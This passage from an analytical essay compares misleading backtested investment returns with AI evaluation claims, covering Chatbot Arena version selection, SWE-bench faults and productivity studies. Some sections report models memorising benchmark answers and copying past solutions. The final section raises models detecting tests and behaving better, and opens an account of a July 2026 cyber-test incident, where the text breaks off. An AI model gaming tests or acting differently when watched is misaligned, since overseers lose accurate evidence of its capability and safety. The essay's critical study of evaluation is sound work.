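dollars, a gain of about 2,650%. Rounding probably explains the small difference from Titan's figure, since a three-week gain of 21.13% gives 2,700%. At the same rate, $10,000 would become about $275,000 after one year, $7.5 million after two and $207 million after three.

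Annualizing a three-week return magnifies luck. If a crypto portfolio has an annual volatility of 80%, its three-week returns have a standard deviation of about 19%. Even with an expected return of zero, it would have roughly a one in seven chance of gaining at least 21% in three weeks, and its manager could then advertise an annualized return of 2,700%. A 10% gain would annualize to only about 420%.

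Kanter, Monaco and Cruz (2023), in *5 Takeaways From SEC's First Marketing Rule Action*, list what Titan failed to disclose in the advertisements:

- that the account was hypothetical and had made no actual trades
- that the figure came from only three weeks
- that the return over those weeks was 21%
- that Titan had assumed the same return every three weeks for a year
- how likely Titan thought that was
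- whether the figure was net of fees

Titan provided some caveats, but only behind links labelled "Disclosures" and "Track Record." There, Titan said that the calculation used "short-term results" and was "not indicative of future expectations." The SEC objected that this information was less clear and prominent than the 2,700%. Placement was probably not the worst fault, since the position of a standard warning mattered little in the experiments on fund advertisements. The most useful missing facts were the 21% and the three weeks, because they let a reader see how weak the basis for the projection is.

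Titan also lacked the required policies for matching hypothetical results to their audience. The Marketing Rule applied only because Titan had chosen to follow it from June 2021, before compliance became mandatory in November 2022 (Mayer Brown, *US SEC Brings First "Marketing Rule" Action*, 2023).

The settlement came to $1,050,052, made up of $192,454 in profits, $7,598 in interest and an $850,000 penalty. Titan distributed the money to 19,164 clients, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Titan Global Capital Management USA LLC* (2025). The case also covered other violations, such as contradictory statements about who held clients' crypto assets, so the penalty was not for the 2,700% claim alone.

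### Later Marketing Rule cases

The SEC followed the Titan case with groups of settlements, which it called a sweep.

| Announced | Firms | Total penalties | Penalty per firm | Main violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 9 | $850,000 | $50,000 to $175,000 | Hypothetical performance on public websites without the required policies |
| April 2024 | 5 | $200,000 | $20,000 to $100,000 | The same |
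| September 2024 | 9 | $1,240,000 | $60,000 to $325,000 | Untrue or unsupported claims, and missing disclosures about testimonials, endorsements and ratings |

According to the law firm Goodwin (2023), the nine firms in the first group had shown model or backtested returns, and each managed between $42 million and $1.28 billion. The SEC (2023) found that two of them had also failed to keep copies of their advertisements.

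GeaSphere paid half of the total in the April 2024 group. It had also advertised misleading model performance and could not substantiate some of its figures (SEC, 2024). In the September 2024 cases, which were not mainly about hypothetical performance, one firm had claimed to belong to an organisation that did not exist, and several could not support their claim to give conflict-free advice (SEC, 2024).

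The law firm Vedder Price notes further Marketing Rule settlements in June and August 2024. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, describes a case in which an adviser paid $430,000 and agreed to review its policies on advertising hypothetical performance.

A limited search found no comparable group of cases from 2025 or 2026, but enforcement may be about to increase. In *By creating a new AI and exams position, SEC may be ramping* (July 2026), Nicodemus interpreted the new position as a possible sign of this.

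### False statements and misleading results

The SEC brought its case against F-Squared six years before it adopted the Marketing Rule. It could punish the firm without a special rule about backtests because an adviser who says that real money earned a return when it did not has made a false statement of fact. F-Squared's claim would have been false even if its arithmetic had been correct, because the record would still have been a backtest.

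Titan's 2,700% figure was correct, but it measured something no sensible investor would want to know. General fraud law can cover such a figure when the seller leaves out facts that would change its meaning, and the SEC found that Titan had broken a general antifraud provision as well as the Marketing Rule. But without a special rule, the regulator has to argue in each case that the missing facts were important enough to make the advertisement misleading. The Marketing Rule instead sets out in advance that the seller must explain its assumptions and choose a suitable audience.

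In the September 2023 cases, the SEC had to show only that the nine firms had advertised hypothetical performance to the general public without the required policies. It did not have to prove that any of them had miscalculated its returns or misled a particular client. This makes enforcement much easier, but an adviser with an accurate, carefully explained backtest can still break the rule by putting it on a public website.

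Neither approach deals fully with selection. Suppose F-Squared had labelled AlphaSector's track record as a backtest, calculated it correctly and shown it only to professional investors. It would have made no false statement about the strategy's history, yet those investors might not have learned how many portfolio rules it had tried. A genuine benchmark score raises the same problem if it comes from the best of many private versions of an AI model.

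### Evidence on deterrence

The SEC charged more than 60 advisers through sweeps and similar investigations in the 2024 fiscal year. The law firm Sidley (2024) says the sweeps were meant partly to send "a stronger message to the market." Their effect on other firms is hard to measure because the number of cases depends on how hard the SEC looks as well as on how many firms break the rule, and the settlements do not show how many other advisers changed their advertisements.

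Four of the five firms in the April 2024 group had taken corrective steps before the SEC contacted them, which is the best sign that enforcement had an effect. Those four paid $20,000 to $30,000 each. The September 2023 cases may have prompted the corrections, but the SEC did not say so, and the firms could have acted on legal advice or the SEC's earlier published warnings.

The two penalties differed in how strongly they would deter a false claim. F-Squared gave up $30 million and paid another $5 million. If the amount given up is all a firm gains from a false claim, a firm that cared only about money would profit on average unless its chance of getting caught was above 30/35, or 86%. For Titan, whose penalty was more than four times its disgorged profits, that threshold is 19%. The calculation leaves out legal costs, lost clients and personal liability, which can matter more than the fine.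 F-Squared filed for bankruptcy in 2015, and Present owed millions personally.

The two kinds of violation also differ in how likely they are to be detected. An SEC examiner can find a backtest on a public website by reading the page. F-Squared used its false record for five years, and uncovering it required documents beyond the advertisements.

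## Chatbot Arena and the choice of the best private result

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Developers often quote its ratings when they launch a model. In 2025, researchers reported that some large developers had tested many private versions of a model there before publishing a score for one, much as an adviser might run many backtests and advertise the best.

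### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates every competitor's strength from all the paired results at once. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the estimated probability that a voter prefers A, leaving ties aside, is

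$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their contests, and a model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. Few users would notice a 10-point difference, but it can change a model's rank considerably. In the first week of September 2026, the top model had 1,507 points, the second had 1,505 and the eighth had 1,494, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

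### Private versions and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 2 million Arena contests and on leaderboard records for 243 models from 42 developers. The public records leave out private tests, so to find them the researchers had a program take part in 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and ask the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 7 private versions to Amazon, 10 to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. They found none from academic laboratories. A smaller search of the Arena's separate leaderboard for image questions found 16 more from Meta.

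These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, and the researchers could not identify the makers of 14 other models. They also never saw the private versions' scores, so they could not check whether Meta published its highest scorer. Many of them worked for Cohere, which competes with the firms they criticised, as The Decoder points out. But the Arena's operators defended the private testing of several versions and did not deny that developers did it.

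Private tests also give developers data, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question that Arena users ask it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When Cohere tested three versions instead of one, the share of questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

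Past questions are useful to a developer partly because users repeat them. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To test whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They then had an AI judge compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena questions.

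| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any gain on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which suggests overfitting to the kind of questions asked on the Arena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes and so cannot show a gain on the Arena itself. ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena ratings (98.6%), but the correlation might be weaker for a model trained on Arena questions. The experiment therefore gives no reliable estimate of how many rating points a model would gain from training on the data.

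The two sides also seemed to disagree about how much of the Arena's activity involved open models. LMArena put the figure at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting less than 9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, the researchers' total is 38.6%, so most of the gap came from how each side defined "open".

### Luck in the best of 27 scores

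If Meta's 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had independent random errors, the highest rating would on average be about 2.0 standard errors too high. This follows from the same best-of-$N$ formula that applies to worthless trading strategies.

The number of points in one standard error depends on the number of votes. In September 2026, the Arena rated the top model 1,507 ± 5 after 27,189 votes. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 2.6 points. Private versions may leave the site with far fewer votes, since the Arena's current minimum is 1,000. Singh and colleagues calculate that a model with $n$ votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$, which gives the first two rows of this table.

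| Votes for each version | Standard error in points | Expected excess of the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 27,189 | 2.6 | 5 |

The first two rows may be slightly low, because the same formula would give only 2.1 points for the third row. An excess of 13 points would have raised the eighth model in the September ranking to the same score as the first.

Cohere ran a small test of this effect by submitting the same model, Aya Vision 8B, under two names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by submitting a model twice and publishing the higher score. With intervals of about ±21 points, doing so would inflate the rating by about 6 points on average.

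The errors in real versions' ratings are partly correlated. Most of the errors are separate because different people vote on each version, whereas versions tested on a fixed benchmark all answer the same questions. But the versions face many of the same opponents, and an error in an opponent's rating shifts all of their ratings in the same direction. A correlation of 0.2 between the errors would reduce the 13 points to about 11.

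The versions also differ in quality, since developers vary the training data and style on purpose. Two different versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions with 3,000 votes each, and their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative value from Singh and colleagues. The best score would then be about 42 points above the average version's true rating. About 38 of those points would reflect real differences in quality, and 4 would be luck. Real differences make private testing more valuable to the developer, but they also make the winning score more accurate, because the winner is more likely to be a better version.

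This distinction explains much of the dispute over the size of the effect. In the researchers' simulation, choosing the best of 20 different versions raised the score by about 50 points, and they treated the whole gain as a distortion. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions, which conflicts with its main text.) LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. Its own simulation, with identical versions, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best-of-$N$ formula gives about 14 points for that case, so the two sides roughly agree on how much luck alone raises the score.

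In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Chatbot Arena's operators argue that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job." This is a good defence if the developer releases the version that won, but a weaker one when the rankings are used to compare developers. If one company tests 27 versions and an equally capable rival tests one, the first will probably rank higher, even though the rival might have had a better version that it never tried.

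### The Llama 4 ranking

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for public download in April 2025. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on a blog, cited an Arena rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version," not the version people could download.

The operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When the operators ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Several older models ranked higher, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

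A Meta spokesperson called the experimental model "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena" (AI News). The Arena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also promised to tighten the policy. But heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

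The main problem here is that the rating of 1,417 described a different model from the one Meta released. This matters more than luck in choosing among equal versions, and another 20,000 votes might have confirmed the rating without fixing it. F-Squared also advertised a record that its product had not earned, but it lied about where the record came from, whereas Meta mentioned an experimental version. Meta's claim was closer to Titan's 2,700%. The number was genuine, but readers needed to know that they could not download the model behind it and that the released model behaved differently.

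### Changes to the Arena's rules

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. According to TechCrunch, the operators rejected these proposals because it "makes no sense to show scores for pre-release models." They also denied favouring large companies. They said their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. They had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025.

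Chatbot Arena offered to label a released model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label would stay until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since superseded, records other changes from mid-2025. It stated explicitly that every developer could test several versions, and it introduced a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. From July 2025, the operators also promised to release all votes behind the public leaderboard.

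By 30 April 2026, the label covered any model tested privately before its release, however many versions were tested. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls such a score "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes, but does not say how many are enough. Developers can also have a model listed shortly before its official release if they confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule directly addresses what happened with Llama 4.

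The policy in force in late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still allows developers to test several versions privately. It sets no fixed limit on how many versions they can test and does not require anyone to publish the number. It commits Arena to releasing only "a fraction of the data," a weaker promise than the one from 2025.

The Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. It calculates this range from the uncertainty in all the ratings (Arena). The range helps readers see that a two-point lead means little. But the calculation does not account for selection, so the best of 27 versions gets the same range as a model its developer tested only once, if their ratings and intervals are the same.

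The operators also have a commercial interest in keeping developers satisfied. They sell detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and by June 2026 these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Publishing the scores of failed versions would probably upset some of these customers, though the sales are not evidence that payment affects a model's rank.

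### Fresh votes and unreported backtests

A reader of the leaderboard, like a client who sees an adviser's best backtest, sees a winning result without learning how many others the seller tried. Koehler and Mercer's participants were more cautious when they were told this number, but the Arena does not give it to its readers. Unlike an adviser's discarded backtests, the private tests run on the Arena's own site, so it could easily count the versions and report the total without relying on the developer.

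New evidence also arrives much faster than in finance, where an investor may need about four years of live results to judge a strategy. Votes made after a developer has chosen its version are out-of-sample because they did not influence the choice. Claude Fable 5, the top model in the September 2026 ranking, joined the main leaderboard on 10 June, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Its 27,189 votes average about 300 a day, so collecting 2,000 new ones takes about a week.

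If the Arena combines fresh votes with the old ones, the error shrinks gradually. Suppose a version has 3,000 private votes and its rating is 13 points too high through luck. After 2,000 fresh votes, the combined rating would still be about 8 points too high, and after 24,000 it would be about 1.4 points too high. Counting only fresh votes would remove the error at once but widen the interval. The Arena can do this. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four specialised leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, although the changelog gives no reason. However, the developer may advertise the early rating before it settles.

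The chosen version may actually be better than the rejected ones, whereas a worthless trading strategy remains worthless however many others it beat. The version's advantage should also last, because copying by other developers does not erode it the way copying by traders erodes a profitable pattern. New rivals can still push the model down the ranking.

But a version that voters prefer is not necessarily more useful at work. The experimental Llama 4 suggests that length, formatting and emoticons can win votes. The Arena can adjust its ratings statistically for style, but only for the features it measures. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that a Gemini model had ranked first by a wide margin despite doing worse in his own use. New votes would not correct this kind of bias, because the new voters are likely to share the old voters' tastes.

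## SWE-bench scores and real programming work

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known benchmark that grades code by running tests. It has 500 repair tasks from public code repositories. Because a program does the grading, emoticons can't raise a model's score as they can on Chatbot Arena. Developers have routinely quoted SWE-bench Verified scores when releasing new models. Auditors have since found serious faults in the benchmark, and other researchers have measured what happens when programmers use AI at work.

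### How the benchmark marks a repair

On GitHub, a site for sharing code, people report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer can answer with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue that one of 12 Python projects resolved by merging a pull request.

The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the other checks that the rest of the software still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

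The original SWE-bench, from 2023, included many unfair tasks. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, and in 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, later estimated that 5% to 10% of these 500 tasks still had errors.

### Broken tests and memorised answers

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Even if the 362 tasks outside the audit had no faults, 16% of the whole benchmark would be faulty.

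In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a model that solved the problem but used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked functionality that the description did not mention. For example, one task came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

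OpenAI also tested for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to elicit what they had memorised. GPT-5.2 reproduced the reference fix for one task after being given a fragment of its description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment from another fix word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash output details of a third from little more than its identification number. These examples prove that the models' training data included some of the answers, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorised.

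Unfair tests make a score too low by rejecting correct work, while memorization makes it too high. A model that has memorized the original fix can even pass an unfair test, because it can use the function name the test expects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included, from memory, the software version that had introduced a setting the task description did not ask for.

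Suppose that all 82 faulty tasks are impossible without such knowledge, and that two models take the test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks solved, out of 418 | 397 (95%) | 368 (88%) |
| Faulty tasks solved from memory, out of 82 | 0 | 31 |
| Score out of 500 | 79.4% | 79.8% |

Model B ranks first although model A is better at programming. A client who does not know how a seller chose a backtested result can still assume that it is probably too high, but a reader cannot assume the same of a SWE-bench Verified score.

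The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, a gain of 30 tasks. Because 82 tasks were faulty and an unknown number had been memorised, a gain of that size is weak evidence of better programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. But the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so its findings do not show that the benchmark was useless for comparing weaker models.

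The test setup also affects scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its software and raised its limits on how much text a model could process. After these changes, the scores of the models it retested improved significantly.

### The recommended replacement

OpenAI recommended replacing the old benchmark with a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

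An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Neither review covered the tasks the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks solved, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes must have come from broken ones. With the lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is 56.

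Some of those passes happened because a few tests check too little and accept an incomplete fix. The engineers considered this the main fault in about 69 tasks. In other cases, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI deletes the records of later changes and blocks internet access to prevent such copying on SWE-bench Verified.

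### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers would accept

Even a fair test covers only part of what a maintainer cares about. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches, or proposed fixes, by five AI models. Of them, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

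The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, which raised the average from about 21% of tasks to about 31%. On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks. METR puts the gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate at 24 percentage points, which means that roughly half the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

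The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68% figure is based on only 47 human fixes, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars don't include. If the true figure were 55%, the gap would be about 18 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would be about 30.

Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of these faults, and does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

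### Timing programmers with and without AI

A model that often needs correction can still save its user time, but AI slowed programmers down in a study from early 2025, when the best models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

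That result is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. In an update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both estimates are compatible with no effect.

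METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and others probably declined because the pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

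Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks and 80% on three others of equal length. The average saving is 31%, but if the programmer keeps those three out of the experiment, the measured saving will be 10%. This kind of selection makes AI look worse than it is, the opposite of what happens when a firm advertises its best backtest.

Asking programmers directly avoids the refusals but relies on their judgement, which was badly wrong in the 2025 trial. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable as before, depending on how the question was worded. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

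A newer study design compares two AI models, so no participant has to work without AI. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. This is good evidence that the newer model was more useful for that task, but the study covered only one task.

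### From code changes to finished software

Company records cover far more work than an experiment can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers at a software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active programmer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

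AI may not have caused all of that increase. When the researchers compared each programmer with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output to 46% above its earlier level. Their estimates of the average effect of starting to use AI ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. They consider the firm an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

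The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target of this kind gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise. However, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools did much of the reviewing instead, so some faults may have gone unnoticed.

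By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the firm's pull requests, and the firm still merged about 85% of them. METR's maintainers accepted a much smaller share of AI's work. The firm's programmers were using newer models and could correct a change before and after submitting it, which METR's models could not do. The firm had also begun to approve some changes automatically, so a merge no longer always meant that a person had approved the code.

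More code does not lead to a proportional increase in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub users to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar users from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

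| Monthly activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Either the additional apps were poor or users had not yet found them.

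Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For one stage, with equal weights chosen for illustration, this gives

$$Y = \left(\frac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \frac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is the work that AI speeds up, $H$ is human effort and $Y$ is the output. All three start at 1. If $A$ rises to 2.8 and $H$ stays the same, $Y$ rises to 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26, because people still have to review the code and prepare the release.

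Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck across 718 firms. After the firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

### Getting the same question right every time

A single score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

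The higher and lower figures can both be correct. If a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly and its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting four in a row right. For a job of twenty steps, the chance falls to 54%. A buyer who wants a model to work unsupervised needs the lower figure, which measures consistency, while one who will check each answer can rely more on the single-try score.

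These results do not show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong in four tries. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results may have little bearing on programming, which mostly involves text.

### Several gaps, and the missing live return

Suhonen and colleagues could compare the banks' backtests directly with live results because both were Sharpe ratios. Each of the AI studies changes something different between its two numbers. The audits found errors in the test itself, the maintainers applied a stricter standard to the same code, and *Humanity's First Exam* required repeated success. The difference between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases mostly reflects human work, so even a perfectly accurate benchmark score would not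 reduce it for a developer's customers.

Combining these figures into one discount for AI claims would therefore be a mistake. For example, a developer who says a model will double a company's output is making a prediction about the company as well as the model.

Benchmarks do carry information about usefulness, and METR warns against ignoring them. In its own results, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 30 out of 95 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 51 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the maintainers accepted many more of the newer model's patches. Demirer and colleagues also found that each generation of tools raised output further and that the gains followed major model launches.

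Scores are a poorer guide to small differences. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, close to Claude Opus 4's 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 63, but its code was clearly worse. Test scores and usefulness have both risen over time, so when a new model scores much higher than an old one, it is probably more useful. Five models are too few to show whether this also holds for the higher-scoring of two rivals released in the same month.

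The closest equivalent to a live return is probably a record of work that somebody accepted and kept. Epoch AI studied 7,524 merged changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, from April 2025 to June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. The changes went into a real product, but the hours are estimates, and the total reflects the engineers' skill as well as their tools.

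An account statement shows what one strategy earned. Records of programming work rarely isolate one model's effect, because people get better at using the tools while AI developers keep replacing the models. He et al. tried to measure how much each of three model releases had added at their firm. As a check, they also estimated the effect of an imaginary release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found it was as large as the effects of the real ones. Assigning models at random, as METR did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, solves this problem, but only for the tasks in the experiment.

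## Safety test results and behaviour outside the test

When an AI developer claims that a model is safe, it usually points to tests in which the model did nothing harmful, and readers infer that the model will be equally harmless in use. That inference can fail in three ways. The test may not match the conditions of use, because customers bring different tasks and tools. The testers may fail to find everything the model can do, perhaps because they stop too early. Or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

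A backtest can also miss the conditions of use, for example by leaving out trading costs. But evaluation awareness has no counterpart in backtesting, because the recorded prices are fixed. Traders who learn of a strategy may change their behaviour, which affects only later prices.

### What a clean record still allows

Even a perfect result on a realistic test leaves room for rare harms. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time is

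$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If a model completes 1,000 test trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would cause about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to show that. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing this test, and would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

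| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Safety trials are often not independent. If a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 1,000 runs count as only 100 independent trials. The limit then rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what users will do.

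### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" challenge, which required the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its normal practice at the time, and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

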